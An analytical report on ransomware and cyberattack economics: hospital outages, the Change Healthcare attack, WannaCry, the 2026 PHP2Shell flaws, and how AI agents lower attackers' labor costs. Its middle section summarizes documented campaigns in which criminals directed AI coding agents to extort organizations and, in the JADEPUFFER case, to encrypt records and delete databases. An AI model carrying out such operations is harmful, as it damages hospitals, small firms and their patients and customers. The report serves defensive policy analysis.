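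Neprash and colleagues found no additional deaths among patients already in neighboring hospitals. However, their estimate for the single nearest hospital is too imprecise to rule out an increase of almost one death per 100 patients. They also studied people who already had a bed, while Pham and colleagues studied people who still had to get to a hospital, so both results could be right.

Neighboring hospitals get paid for treating the extra patients, so they recover at least part of the cost. But nobody compensates the patients who wait longer, so their losses are an externality.

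### Change Healthcare and unpaid doctors

In February 2024, a ransomware attack on Change Healthcare spread harm through the payment system, rather than through diverted ambulances as in San Diego. Change, a subsidiary of the insurer UnitedHealth Group, passes claims from hospitals and doctors to insurers for payment. UnitedHealth's chief executive, Andrew Witty, later told Congress that the intruders used stolen login details to get in through a remote-access portal that didn't require a second proof of identity. They deployed ransomware, and Change shut down its systems on February 21.

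The attack exposed the health information of more than 190 million people and left hospitals and clinics short of cash for wages, according to *New study reveals overpayments and underparticipation in federal relief program* (McDill, 2025). Doctors kept treating patients but couldn't bill for the work, so even a small practice with perfect security could have run out of money.

The American Medical Association surveyed practices about five weeks into the outage (AMA, 2024). Roughly 80 percent reported losing revenue from unpaid claims, 55 percent had used personal funds to cover the practice's expenses, 44 percent couldn't buy supplies and 31 percent couldn't make payroll. Only 15 percent had reduced their office hours, so at first owners and employees seem to have absorbed more of the loss than patients did.

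These percentages probably overstate how common the trouble was. The survey was informal and used a convenience sample of more than 1,400 respondents, according to the AMA's newsletter of April 19, 2024. Practices in difficulty had more reason to answer, and only 786 respondents answered the questions about personal funds and payroll. But the survey did reach small practices, since 78 percent of respondents worked in practices with ten or fewer physicians, according to Fox in *Small medical practices will close because of Change cyberattack, says AMA*.

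The problems lasted for months. The AMA's newsletter of May 3, 2024 reported a second survey, in which 62 percent of respondents were still using personal funds and 34 percent couldn't make payroll. More than a quarter said their revenue in the past week had been more than 70 percent lower than in a normal week before the attack.

Most practices in the first survey got no outside help. A quarter had received help from UnitedHealth or its subsidiary Optum, and 12 percent from the federal agency that runs Medicare, according to the College of American Pathologists (CAP). The agency advanced $3.3 billion to health care providers, to be repaid from their future Medicare payments. Hospitals received $2.2 billion of it.

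McDill describes an analysis in which Neprash's team compared these advances with the losses of nearly 4,400 hospitals. Only 11 percent of the hospitals applied and received money. The recipients' Medicare revenue had fallen by an average of 66 percent in the first six weeks, though most received more than they had lost. More than 300 other hospitals had comparable or worse losses and got nothing. These hospitals were more likely to be rural and outside large hospital systems. Providers had to apply and attest that the attack had disrupted their claims, which is easier for a hospital with a finance department than for one where a few people do everything. Absorptive capacity seems to affect which hospitals get rescue money, as well as which can use security tools.

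UnitedHealth was very clearly the cheapest cost avoider in the Change Healthcare attack. Requiring a second proof of identity on one portal would have cost it very little, and family doctors could not have prevented the attack however much they spent. Some practices have sued to recover their losses.

### Rural hospitals

Attackers have hit rural hospitals less often than large urban ones. Critical access hospitals, a Medicare category for small and mostly rural hospitals, make up 7 percent of the attacked hospitals in the appendix by Neprash and colleagues but 28 percent of the unattacked ones in the same states. *Characteristics of short-term acute care hospitals that experienced a ransomware attack* reports average revenue of $361 million for attacked hospitals and $222 million for the rest. Attacked hospitals were also somewhat more likely to be profitable. Attacks on small hospitals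 may be less likely to enter the database, but the pattern matches the breach records for other industries.

A ransomware attack does more damage at a rural hospital, partly because other hospitals are farther away. *What happens to rural hospitals during a ransomware attack?* (2024), another study from Neprash's team, found that the nearest unattacked hospital was four to seven times farther away, in distance and travel time, for attacked rural hospitals than for attacked urban ones. An ambulance diverted from Fisher-Titus in Ohio might have to drive for an hour, while one in San Diego could go across town.

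The same study found that inpatient admissions fell by about as much at rural hospitals (15 percent) as at urban ones (17 percent), but emergency visits fell by 10 percent at rural hospitals and 19 percent at urban ones. A likely explanation is that rural patients have nowhere else to go. If so, rural staff have to treat a larger share of their usual emergency patients without working computers.

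Rural hospitals also have less money to get through the disruption. Outpatient visits fell by 35 percent at rural hospitals and 22 percent at urban ones in the first week. Fisher-Titus lost money in 2024, so it had no profit to cover a few bad weeks. Old equipment also makes attacks harder to prevent. Hospitals keep some scanners and laboratory machines after the manufacturers stop supporting their software, and McGlave and colleagues mention old software that hospitals don't patch often enough as one way intruders get in. Replacing a working scanner because its software is out of date is hard to justify at a hospital that is losing money.

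A ransomware attack can contribute to a hospital's closure. St. Margaret's Health closed its hospital in Spring Valley, Illinois, in June 2023, two years after an attack that kept it from billing insurers for months. Its leaders blamed the attack, the COVID-19 pandemic and a staff shortage, so no one can say whether the hospital would have survived without the attack. There is no systematic evidence yet on how often attacks contribute to closures. The first study of ransomware's long-term effects on rural hospitals and hospitals that serve many poor patients was funded only in July 2026 (McDill, 2026, *New study to examine the effects of ransomware attacks*).

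### Hospital attacks in 2026

Disruptions in autumn 2026 followed the same patterns. Monadnock Community Hospital in New Hampshire began turning ambulances away on November 9 and was still doing so more than three weeks later. By then, nearby Cheshire Medical Center was asking ambulance crews to take noncritical patients elsewhere when that was safe (EMS1, *Cyber incident puts N.H. hospital on diversion, stresses another*, 2026). Monadnock also postponed elective care. Two days into the outage, a cyberattack was only suspected (Topping, *Monadnock Community Hospital in New Hampshire diverts ambulances amid suspected cyber incident*, 2026).

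Community Medical Center in Falls City, Nebraska, kept its emergency room open after a cyberattack in October but sent critical patients elsewhere. Its staff worked on paper while the hospital replaced its computers and network (DysruptionHub, *Cyberattack diverts critical patients from Community Medical Center in Nebraska*, 2026). A month earlier, an outage at Cedar County Memorial Hospital in Missouri disrupted records, the transfer of scans and the routing of emergency patients. A ransomware group called Wallstreet claimed responsibility, but the hospital had not confirmed ransomware or data theft when DysruptionHub reported the claim (*Ransomware group claims attack on Missouri’s Cedar County Memorial Hospital*, 2026).

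The University of New Mexico's health system, which has the state's only Level 1 trauma center (the highest grade), recovered much faster from an attack on October 26. Employees got a phone alert to unplug their desktop computers. *University of New Mexico hospital diverts ambulances after cyberattack* (Greig, 2026) reports that the system diverted ambulances for only about two hours and began restoring its computers the same afternoon. It still had to cancel outpatient surgery and appointments for the rest of the day. *Cyberattack forces N.M.'s only Level 1 trauma center to divert ambulances* (EMS1, 2026) also mentions a claimed theft of patient and employee data. Large institutions may be better at containing attacks, though the attacks may also have differed in severity.

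It is unknown whether attackers used AI in any of the four cases. At Monadnock and Cedar County, even the cause of the outage was unconfirmed in the first reports.

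## Attacks run with AI in 2025 and 2026

Weak organizations have long been protected because few criminals have both the skill and the time to attack them. Murphy and Stone (2025) argue in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* that AI is removing this protection. If they are right, attackers should reach smaller victims as hacking takes less skill and time. Campaigns in 2025 and 2026 allow a first test of this prediction, although there is no information about the victims' size for two of the three best-documented ones.

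### The shortage of skilled attackers

Many firms do little to protect themselves. Murphy and Stone cite a British government survey in which only 32 percent of businesses had a policy to install security updates within two weeks, 40 percent had adopted two-factor authentication, and 19 percent had given any staff security training in the past year. Most such firms still avoid a ruinous attack, which Murphy and Stone attribute to a shortage of criminal labor. Until recently, a person had to pick the target, find a way in and work out what was worth stealing. People with these skills can usually earn a good living legally, while crime risks arrest. Even the Conti ransomware gang had open positions with demanding requirements, which suggests it could have attacked more victims with more staff.

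On this view, a firm that neglects security is taking a gamble that has mostly worked so far. Such firms tend to raise their security budgets only after an attack.

A criminal can hand much of the work of an attack to an AI agent and run several attacks at once. People with little training can attempt attacks that used to take years of study. AI also makes attackers harder to identify. Investigators often rely on reused tools, habits and working hours, but an AI model can write new tools, runs at all hours and may hold no information about who is operating it. Murphy and Stone expect investigators to develop new methods in time, so this advantage may be temporary.

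Attackers may also have spared many targets because they feared provoking a government. Murphy and Stone doubt that this restraint would last if attacks became cheap, since many more attackers would all have to show it. Attackers also misjudge the damage they will do. The gang accused of the 2021 attack on Colonial Pipeline, which set off panic buying of gasoline in the American South, said it had not meant to cause fuel shortages.

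### When an attack pays

The economic part of the argument is that an attack pays when p × V > C, where p is the probability of success, V is what the attacker expects to collect if it succeeds, and C is the cost of trying, including labor and the risk of prison.

The table applies the rule to two imaginary firms. The small one has $5 million in revenue, so a typical ransom demand would be about $65,000. If three in ten such victims pay around $60,000, V is $18,000. The other numbers are guesses that illustrate the mechanism.

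| | Small firm | Large firm |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of success (p) | 10% | 2% |
| Expected payoff after a success (V) | $18,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Expected takings (p × V) | $1,800 | $20,000 |
| Cost of trying, before AI | $5,000 | $10,000 |
| **Expected profit, before AI** | **−$3,200** | **$10,000** |
| Cost of trying, after a 90% fall | $500 | $1,000 |
| **Expected profit, after the fall** | **$1,300** | **$19,000** |

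Before attacks became cheaper, the small firm was safe if an attacker's chance of success was below 28 percent. Afterward, it was safe only if that chance was below 3 percent, even though nothing about the firm had changed.

Cheaper hacking makes small firms worth attacking too, but the large firm is still about 15 times as profitable to attack. Attackers with limited time will therefore still start with large firms and get to small ones only if they have time left.

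AI agents supply some of that capacity, but criminals also have to negotiate, collect the money and launder it, and AI may reduce that work much less. In Claims Journal's *Overwhelmed Cyber Firms Turn Away Hack Victims as AI-Powered Attacks Surge* (2026), Guy Segal, who runs the Israeli security company Sygnia, describes an American firm that tried to pay a ransomware gang in October 2026. The gang replied, "We are too busy currently. Please wait patiently." A gang that can't keep up with victims who are ready to pay has little reason to look for poorer ones.

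### What happens when only one side invests

In 2019, Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe made a more hopeful argument about what happens when attackers and defenders both invest more. According to Murphy and Stone's summary, extra investment helps attackers when overall investment is low and helps defenders when it is high. An attacker needs only one flaw that the defender has missed. When neither side looks hard, they rarely find the same flaws, so an attacker can use most of the flaws it finds. But a fixed system has a limited number of flaws, and a defender who looks hard enough can find and fix them all.

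Suppose a system has three flaws, and an attacker and a defender search for them independently, each with some probability of finding any given flaw. The attacker gets in if it finds at least one flaw that the defender hasn't fixed.

| Attacker's chance of finding each flaw | Chance of a break-in if the defender keeps pace | Chance of a break-in if the defender stays at 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 25% | 25% |
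| 50% | 58% | 83% |
| 90% | 25% | 99% |
| 99% | 3% | 99.9% |

Garfinkel and Dafoe found that a defender who keeps pace with attackers is worse off at first but much better off later. A defender who doesn't improve only becomes worse off. Murphy and Stone criticize later work on AI and hacking for comparing the tools available to each side without asking whether defenders will use them. Some defenders may not improve because they lack the ability to learn and use new tools.

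Real systems are also messier than the example. Organizations keep adding software and staff, and even repairs can introduce new flaws, so defenders never finish securing their systems.

### Documented campaigns and their victims

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025), published in August, describes how criminals used AI coding agents to scale up data theft and extortion. In one operation, an attacker used Anthropic's own agent to target at least 17 organizations, including some in health care, emergency services, government and religion. The attacker threatened to publish stolen data instead of locking it. Some ransom demands exceeded $500,000, according to a company statement quoted by The Hacker News (2025), while The Japan Times (2025) gave a range of $75,000 to $500,000.

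If the demands followed the typical ratio of 1.3 percent of revenue, the victims had revenues of roughly $6 million to $38 million, which would make them small or mid-sized. But that ratio comes from ransomware and may not hold for a church or a government office whose data someone threatens to publish. The victims' sectors are a slightly better clue than the demands, because they include many organizations with weak defenses and sensitive records.

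This case supports the claim that AI saves criminals labor. Jacob Klein, head of Anthropic's threat intelligence team, said that one person could now do what might have taken a team of sophisticated attackers (OODA Loop, *Vibe hacking is now a top AI threat*).

A campaign in early 2026 is better evidence that AI lets more people carry out attacks. Between January 11 and February 18, a Russian-speaking individual or small group got into more than 600 firewall devices in over 55 countries, according to *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026) from AWS, Amazon's cloud computing business. AWS rated the attacker's own skill as low to medium and concluded that an operation of this scale would previously have needed a much larger and more skilled team. The attacker succeeded where owners had neglected basic protections, such as strong passwords.

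AWS found no sign that the attacker focused on any sector. When the attacker encountered hardened systems, it gave up and moved on to weaker ones, and its notes described one victim's key systems as "well-protected." The break-even rule predicts this behavior, since persisting takes time and moving to the next target takes almost no effort. This is encouraging for any organization that can manage basic security.

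Some of the poorly defended devices appeared to belong to large organizations or to companies that manage IT for others. A breach at an IT management company can expose its small clients, as happened to Leonardtown in 2021. AWS saw preparations typical of ransomware but reported no ransom demands, so it is unclear what the attacker earned.

In July 2026 the security company Sysdig described an attack in which an AI agent carried out every step, from the break-in to the ransom note. In *JADEPUFFER*, Clark (2026) called it the first documented case of its kind and named the operator JADEPUFFER. The target was a production database server at an unnamed organization. The agent recovered from one failed step in 31 seconds, encrypted 1,342 configuration records and deleted whole databases. It never saved the encryption key, so the victim couldn't have recovered those records even by paying the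 ransom.

This attack looks hopeless as a way to make money. In *The “first” fully agentic ransomware is here, but we aren’t panicking (yet)* (Scholes, 2026), the security analyst Aaron Walton points out that a human still directed the agent and seemed unskilled, because they hadn't kept the keys or supplied a Bitcoin address for payment. Clark is less sure that the operator supplied no address. The one in the ransom note is a standard example from Bitcoin's documentation, but it also belongs to a live wallet, so either the model made it up or the operator really uses it. ZeroFox (2026), another security company, had seen no ready-made kits for such attacks on sale and considered the agents' work unreliable.

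But an incompetent attacker can do just as much damage while earning nothing. Clark notes that running an agent on stolen access to an AI model costs the attacker almost nothing, so even a tiny chance of payment satisfies the break-even rule. Organizations without working backups suffer most, because they can't buy their data back. This operator doesn't seem to be moving toward small victims, however. Sysdig later reported that the operator had begun destroying trained AI models, which can cost more than $500,000 to build and are owned by few small firms.

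A campaign in October 2026 suggests that cheap attacks might be worth running even if few succeed. According to the security company CrowdStrike, a human supervised AI agents that targeted more than 200 organizations in at least 14 countries over 11 days (EconoTimes, *Incident Responders Report Capacity Strain; Research Tracks AI Intrusions*, 2026). CrowdStrike confirmed further activity at only nine of them, less than 5 percent. It linked the campaign to China but not to Chinese intelligence. The motive may not have been money, so the break-even rule applies only loosely.

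### Who waits when responders are full

Victims of a serious attack usually call in specialists to find out how the intruders got in, remove them and help restore systems. In autumn 2026 there were too few of these specialists to meet demand. Executives at three large providers, Mandiant, CrowdStrike and Kroll, told NBC News that some organizations had been unable to get emergency help, EconoTimes reported. On October 29 alone, Sygnia turned away as many victims as it had from January to June. Hogg (2026), in *Cyberattack responders are booked up as agentic AI attacks surge*, reports that Greg Davison spent a weekend taking calls from attacked companies and found that the response firms he tried were fully booked.

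Reuters surveyed 16 security, technology and insurance firms, and most reported sharp increases in October, often between 30 and 100 percent. Kroll reported 72 percent more incidents than a year earlier, and Cisco reported more than double its 2026 average. Rapid7 had 41 percent more incidents but no increase in severe ones. Sophos and Huntress saw no increase in incidents, although Sophos billed 23 percent more hours. Huntress sells mainly to small and mid-sized businesses, so it should have been among the first to notice if attackers had rushed toward small victims in October.

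Marsh, an insurance broker, also saw businesses report more incidents, according to Insurance Journal's *AI Advances Coincide With Sharp Rise in Cyber Incidents, Marsh Data Shows* (2026). Researchers at Palo Alto Networks warned that security teams will have to make structural changes to handle the workload, according to Jones's *Agentic attacks, critical flaws fuel demand for incident response* (2026). Such changes are hard to make in organizations where one person handles security alongside another job.

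The way incident responders sell their services suggests that organizations without a retainer, a contract that arranges help in advance, wait longest. Large organizations often pay for one. Mandiant's retainer promises a response within two hours, according to Google Cloud's *Tackle breaches confidently*. IDC (2025) reviewed response firms and found that clients who pay for higher tiers often get better service and lower hourly rates. Marsh warned in November that clients with retainers may come first, while others get help only if the provider has room. Insurance doesn't necessarily solve this for small firms, because insurers keep lists of approved responders, but listed responders don't have to keep capacity free.

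An organization that can't pay in advance is therefore likely to wait longer and pay more per hour. There are no public figures on waiting times by size of victim. A firm with $5 million in annual revenue that stops operating completely while it waits loses about $96,000 in sales each week, nearly four times the median incident response bill in Verizon's insurance data.

The shortage creates another externality. When a bank with a retainer calls in a team, a clinic without a retainer may wait longer, even though the two have no business with each other. Murphy and Stone similarly warned in 2025 that firms that wait for an attack before spending on security might find no one left to hire after a wave of attacks.

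### Reasons to doubt a shift toward small victims

Capable criminals still go after large organizations. Researchers tied one extortion group, ShinyHunters, to more than half of the confirmed "mega-breaches" of 2026 through the end of May, according to CRN's *10 Major Cyberattacks And Data Breaches In 2026 (So Far)* (2026). On the day Sygnia turned so many victims away, hackers stole $6 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. Both facts fit the table above, in which the large firm remains by far the better target. They are little evidence about small firms, since a list of the biggest breaches can't include them.

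Attackers could also shift from the largest companies to medium-sized ones rather than to the smallest. The risk management firm Black Kite found that ransomware disproportionately hits medium-sized companies (Geller, 2026, *Ransomware disproportionately targets medium-sized firms, straining customer relationships*).

Another objection is that most attacks still rely on old weaknesses. Google's 2026 M-Trends report, which covers Mandiant's investigations from 2025, traced most successful intrusions to human mistakes and weaknesses in organizations' systems (EconoTimes). The firewall campaign and JADEPUFFER fit this pattern, and attackers have only ever exploited a small share of known flaws. This is good reason to doubt that AI has given criminals powerful new methods. But it does little to weaken Murphy and Stone's argument, which is that criminals were short of people rather than ways to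 break in. Clark argues that agents can try every old flaw on neglected systems at almost no cost, which would put the organizations that patch least at greatest risk.

AI also makes defense easier. Murphy and Stone expect defenders eventually to gain a decisive advantage in spotting intruders, because they control their own networks and can watch everything on them. AI could keep an inventory of an organization's systems, too. In 2017 attackers stole records on about 148 million Americans from the credit bureau Equifax through an application that its staff had missed when they installed a patch. An automatic inventory might have caught that application. But Equifax had a security staff and still didn't act on the warnings of an earlier audit, so better information alone might not have prevented the breach.

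Weak organizations will benefit most easily when software makers use AI to improve products those organizations already own. Network monitoring tools are harder to adopt because someone has to fit them to each organization's mix of equipment and pay to keep them running.

The surge in October may also owe less to AI than the headlines suggest. Christiaan Beek of Rapid7 described a climb that had lasted all year and was wary of the idea that criminals with AI were overwhelming defenders. But Google and Mandiant found attackers using AI agents in cases from late August onward, and Mandiant's technology chief said demand had accelerated in the two months before November. Given the timing, AI probably contributed to the surge, but no one has measured how much, and the victim lists that ransomware gangs publish don't record which tools they used.

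### Data that would show a shift

If attackers have moved toward smaller victims, small firms' risk should be growing faster than large firms' risk. A surge in attacks doesn't show this by itself, because if every firm's risk doubled, responders would be overwhelmed but the mix of victims would stay the same.

Insurers could check this, because they know how many policies they have sold to firms of each size and how many claims those firms make. Suppose 2 in 100 small policyholders and 10 in 100 large ones have a ransomware claim in one year. If the figures two years later are 4 and 20, attacks have become more common for firms of both sizes. If they are 6 and 12, attackers have moved toward small firms. That shift would also have to be faster than before to suggest that AI contributed, since in Cyentia Institute's data the gap between small and large firms narrows from 2009 onward, long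 before criminals had AI agents.

Ransom demands could provide a second check. If gangs start attacking firms that used to be too poor to bother with, the smallest demands should get smaller and the median demand should fall, even if large firms face the same demands as before.

Neither measure would tie the change to AI unless investigators also recorded each victim's size and sector and whether the attacker used an AI agent. AWS could reconstruct the firewall campaign in detail only because the attacker left plans and victims' data on an open server, and most investigators won't have that kind of evidence. Response firms could help more simply by publishing the size of the organizations they turn away.

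## When the patch exists but is not installed: WannaCry in 2017 and the PHP flaws of 2026

If Clark is right about AI agents and old flaws, a lot depends on how long a flaw stays open after its patch comes out. In May 2017 the WannaCry worm, a program that spread from computer to computer on its own, struck organizations that had not installed a patch released almost two months earlier. In October 2026 attackers began probing two flaws in PHP, the programming language behind roughly 70 percent of websites, before the patch was out, but by late October nobody had reported mass break-ins.

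### WannaCry and the National Health Service

Microsoft released the patch on March 14, 2017. A month later, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published a hacking tool that the US National Security Agency had reportedly built to exploit the flaw. WannaCry, which combined that tool with ransomware, appeared on May 12, 59 days after the patch. The American and British governments later blamed North Korea for it.

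Britain's National Audit Office described the damage in *Investigation: WannaCry cyber attack and the NHS* (2017, revised 2018). The worm disrupted at least 80 of the 236 NHS trusts in England, the bodies that run hospitals, ambulances and mental health services. It infected 34 of them. The other 46 were disrupted without being infected, in some cases because they shut down email and other systems as a precaution. The worm also infected 595 doctors' practices, about 8 percent of the total. The NHS identified 6,912 canceled appointments and estimated that the total exceeded 19,000, excluding those at doctors' practices. In five areas, patients had to travel farther for emergency care.

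NHS Digital, then the health service's IT body, sent trusts alerts about the patch in March and April 2017. Most of the infected devices ran Windows 7, which Microsoft still supported, so the trusts could have installed it. Before the attack, NHS Digital had inspected 88 trusts and passed none, but it had no power to make them fix anything. It thought trusts overestimated their readiness because they didn't understand the risk, rather than out of neglect.

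Some equipment, such as MRI scanners, had the obsolete Windows XP built in, and trust staff generally couldn't update it because the manufacturers managed the software. The worm reached 1,220 pieces of diagnostic equipment, about 1 percent of the NHS's stock. In liability theory's terms, the cheapest cost avoider was probably the trust for an ordinary Windows 7 computer and the manufacturer for a scanner.

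In October 2018 the Department of Health and Social Care estimated that WannaCry had cost the NHS £92 million. Lost output made up £19 million of this, and nearly all the rest was IT work in the weeks after the attack. Ghafur and colleagues used hospital records to estimate that infected hospitals lost activity worth £5.9 million. The department's figure is broader but rougher, because it assumes that the attack disrupted about 1 percent of NHS care. Taxpayers paid for the repairs, and patients got no compensation for their canceled appointments.

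The damage could easily have been worse. Marcus Hutchins, a 22-year-old security researcher, registered a web address he had found in the worm's code. The worm turned out to shut itself down whenever that address responded, so registering it stopped most of the spread within hours.

### How a patch travels

A patch usually passes through several hands before it protects anyone:

1. Researchers report the flaw to the maintainers, who look after the software and write a fix.
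2. The maintainers publish a fixed version, often as source code.
3. Packagers turn the code into something that a particular operating system can install. A volunteer, Ondřej Surý, prepared packages for the PHP release, according to EconoTimes' *PHP’s Emergency Fixes Highlight Reliance on Limited Security Staff* (2026).
4. Companies that have built the software into their own products check whether the flaw affects them and issue their own updates. Cisco, Fortinet and Red Hat were among those that had published notices a day after the PHP release, as Kovacs (2026), in *Tech and Security Companies Respond to PHP2Shell Vulnerabilities*, reported.
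5. Whoever runs the system installs the update and checks that everything still works. This may be the owner, a hosting company or an equipment manufacturer.

Organizations take a median of 43 days to fully patch a flaw, up from 32, according to Verizon's 2026 Data Breach Investigations Report. Flaws found by AI probably didn't cause the increase, since most of the data predate the 2026 surge in such flaws.

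The number of days matters only relative to how fast attackers move. The table shows the share of systems still unpatched when a working attack starts to spread. It uses a simple model in which operators patch the same fraction of the remaining systems each day.

| Working attack spreads after | Median patch time 43 days | Median patch time 32 days | Median patch time 1 day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 98% | 98% | 50% |
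| 1 week | 89% | 86% | 1% |
| 59 days (WannaCry) | 39% | 28% | almost 0% |

Cutting patching time from 43 days back to 32 would help against an attack as slow as WannaCry, but would do very little against one that arrives within a week. If AI lets attackers build exploits in days, patching somewhat faster won't protect a small organization, which will need updates that install more or less automatically. The model also overstates protection, because some operators never install the patch.

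### The PHP flaws

The delay in fixing PHP began with its maintainers. In 2024 a developer found the first signs of one of the two flaws while repairing something else, according to *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) by the PHP Foundation, which helps pay for the language's upkeep. Nobody could show at the time that an attack would work, and each possible fix risked breaking other software or creating new problems. The security team decided by consensus and had few people who knew that part of the code, so the work stalled repeatedly, a delay the foundation called "a structural failure."

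Audits using AI models ended the delay. On August 11, 2026, Calif, a security company, and OpenAI independently reported that the flaw could let an attacker take over a server, and fixing it became the foundation's top priority. A person had noticed the problem two years earlier, but the audits proved it was dangerous. AI also made the team's job harder. Since July 1, the team had published 15 vulnerabilities and worked through more than 100 reports that were invalid, duplicated or impossible to reproduce.

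The maintainers had prepared the patch in secret with other organizations and planned to publish it on October 22. On October 20, the flaws' identification numbers began circulating online, and the team released the patch less than 23 hours later, on October 21. People soon began calling the two flaws PHP2Shell.

Cloudflare, which filters traffic for many websites, saw thousands of attempted attacks in the ten hours before the announcement and millions by the following day, according to *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says* (Constantin, 2026). German, Dutch and Japanese officials knew of no attempt that had succeeded. The vice-president of Germany's cyber agency said the agency had expected attackers to move much faster.

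Fast patching can't explain the calm. *Reports of PHP bug exploitation attempts grow* (Greig, 2026) cites counts by the scanning company Censys showing that on October 22, more than 41 million internet-facing PHP services were on affected versions and only about 1 million were on fixed ones. That puts about 98 percent on affected versions, although some of these may be safe because Linux distributors often add a fix without changing the version number.

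A better explanation is that the flaws were hard to exploit. Modern operating systems place a program's data at unpredictable positions in memory, which makes this kind of attack unreliable. Many attempts used code that Spencer McIntyre of the security company VulnCheck called "garbage and nonfunctional." Hutchins, whom Greig also quotes, warned that someone had already built a scanner for vulnerable systems, so criminals could have target lists ready when a working exploit appeared.

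Working exploits did exist. SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* reports that by October 26 a researcher at Perplexity had recorded 35 successful break-ins on decoy servers he had set up to be easy targets. The security company Trail of Bits had built an exploit that its chief executive said worked on ordinary servers, but it kept the code private. Palo Alto Networks and Sophos had reported real attacks and then withdrawn the reports.

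What happened after October is less clear. On November 4, the Tom's Hardware headline for *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* (Ferreira, 2026) described a new exploit that "ravages servers." But a month later, Irei (2026), in *PHP2Shell postmortem*, was still asking whether the industry had overreacted, which would be a strange question after a wave of breaches.

### The cost of going offline

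In October, precautions did more visible harm than attackers did. The BBC and the Wikimedia Foundation temporarily limited access to their sites, according to Irei, and Japanese banks and airlines took services offline. Britain's cyber agency told organizations to update immediately and to consider going offline if they couldn't. Heaton (2026) gave small firms similar advice in *Your website probably runs PHP. Get it patched today*.

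That advice can be expensive for a small firm. An online shop with $5 million in annual revenue takes in about $14,000 a day, while the median loss for a small firm in Verizon's insurance data is $38,000. Judged by sales alone, closing for a day makes financial sense only if the chance of an ordinary break-in that day is above about 36 percent. The threshold is actually lower, because the shop saves the cost of goods it doesn't sell and some customers will come back later. It would be lower still if the shop counted the harm to customers whose data could be stolen.

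The alarm probably had some benefits too. Adrian Sanabria, a security analyst, thought everyone had been lucky so far and hoped the hype had gotten technicians the support they needed to patch critical systems. Security staff who lack authority may get that support after a week of headlines, even if their own requests had failed.

### Owners who did nothing

Owners of some of the best-protected small sites did nothing, because their hosting company installed the patch. *Reclaiming the PHP2Shell* (Jadin, 2026) reports that Reclaim Hosting patched all its shared and managed hosting within a day of the release and found no evidence of break-ins. The company also moved managed sites on unsupported versions of PHP to a supported one. Customers of its cloud service, who control their own setup, had to install the fix themselves.

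A more advanced hosting plan isn't always more secure. On a basic shared server, the host controls PHP and can update it for everyone at once. A customer who moves to a more flexible service may become responsible for patching without realizing it.

Hosts can do this with little effort per site because they spread the work over many sites. In *php2shell*, Deniz (2026) described upgrading more than 300 websites in 24 hours, an average of less than five minutes per site. He was promoting the tool he had used, but he plausibly attributed the speed to automated upgrades and an existing list of which servers ran which version of PHP. A clinic with one website would need someone to find out what it runs, make a backup, install the update and test the result.

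Automatic updates go further by removing the need for anyone to act. When WordPress, a program for building websites that runs on PHP, had a critical flaw in July 2026, its developers switched on forced automatic updates for affected versions, according to Wordfence's *wp2shell Aftermath* (2026). Attack attempts began within hours of the announcement, so an owner who patched the next morning might have been too late. One small host, Varial Hosting (2026), reported that sites with automatic updates had the patch the same night.

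Hosts differ in how much they do to protect their customers' sites. After the WordPress flaw, the large host IONOS checked its customers' sites and offered to restore clean backups, but an owner whose site showed signs of a break-in had to log in and give permission. Cloudways' *How We Protected Our Customers from the wp2shell WordPress Core RCE (CVE-2026-63030)* (2026) explains that the company normally leaves WordPress updates to its customers under what it calls a shared responsibility model. An owner who never reads the host's email could miss both the offer of a backup and the need to update.

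There are good reasons not to automate every update. In July 2024 a faulty update from CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, including many in hospitals. A company that can update thousands of clients can also infect them, as happened to Leonardtown through Kaseya. Hospitals have reason to test updates first, because a bad update to a scanner in use could hurt someone. But for an ordinary website whose owner has no technical staff, a broken page that takes an afternoon to fix is a small danger compared with weeks of exposure to attack.

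A patch also doesn't remove an intruder who is already inside. Amazon found an attempt to exploit PHP dated October 17, four days before the release, so it advised checking for break-ins from that date onward, and Heaton passed on the advice. Installing an update doesn't do that check, and most small firms have nobody able to do it.

### Systems that patches don't reach

The October release covered PHP 8.2 and later. Versions 8.1 and older received no official release, according to Censys' *PHP2Shell Exposure Tracker*. The PHP team published corrected source code for three of these older versions, but this helps only operators who can build the software themselves or have a supplier who will.

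In Censys' *Why Are WordPress Sites Still Running EOL PHP?*, the most common PHP version among the WordPress sites observed was 7.4, which ran on more than 20 percent of them even though it lost support in November 2022. Only about 30 percent had a current patch of PHP. An owner can let WordPress update itself and see a reassuring message while the site still runs on a version of PHP that nobody maintains. Moving to a newer version can break old plug-ins, which may cost more to replace than the site earns.

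PHP also runs inside equipment that few people think of as running software, such as network storage boxes and, in Sanabria's example, a 12-year-old D-Link router. An update reaches such a device only if its manufacturer still exists, still supports that model and has a way to deliver the fix. Sanabria rated these devices low risk as long as outsiders can't reach them, so isolating them is a reasonable substitute for patching. NHS trusts could protect their old scanners the same way, and so can operators of industrial controllers. But someone has to know an old device is there to keep it isolated. Trovato et al. (2026) found that many internet-facing systems have already outlived their support, so owners often neither patch nor isolate them.

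Organizations that patched in October soon had to patch again. On November 19, PHP released fixes for seven more critical flaws, one of them left over from an incomplete PHP2Shell fix (Arghire, 2026, *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities*). Another flaw became public two days after the October release, and PHP planned to fix it on November 19 as well (Arghire, 2026, *PHP Readies Critical Security Updates to Patch Another RCE Flaw*). That left it public for almost four weeks without a patch, though administrators could turn off the affected feature.

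### How much patching can prevent

Attackers got in by exploiting a flaw in 31 percent of the breaches in Verizon's 2026 report, but in only 18 percent of the ransomware attacks in Sophos's 2026 survey. Verizon also counts espionage and data theft, where a single flaw in a popular product can produce many victims. Ransomware gangs often buy stolen passwords instead. Verizon also gets much of its data from investigators, while the IT leaders Sophos surveyed may not know how the intruders got in.

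Whether exploited flaws account for 31 or 18 percent of attacks, most attackers got in another way. Perfect patching would not have prevented the attack on Change Healthcare, where the intruders logged in with stolen login details. Some of the exploited flaws were also zero-days, which had no patch when attackers used them, so faster patching could have stopped an even smaller share of attacks.

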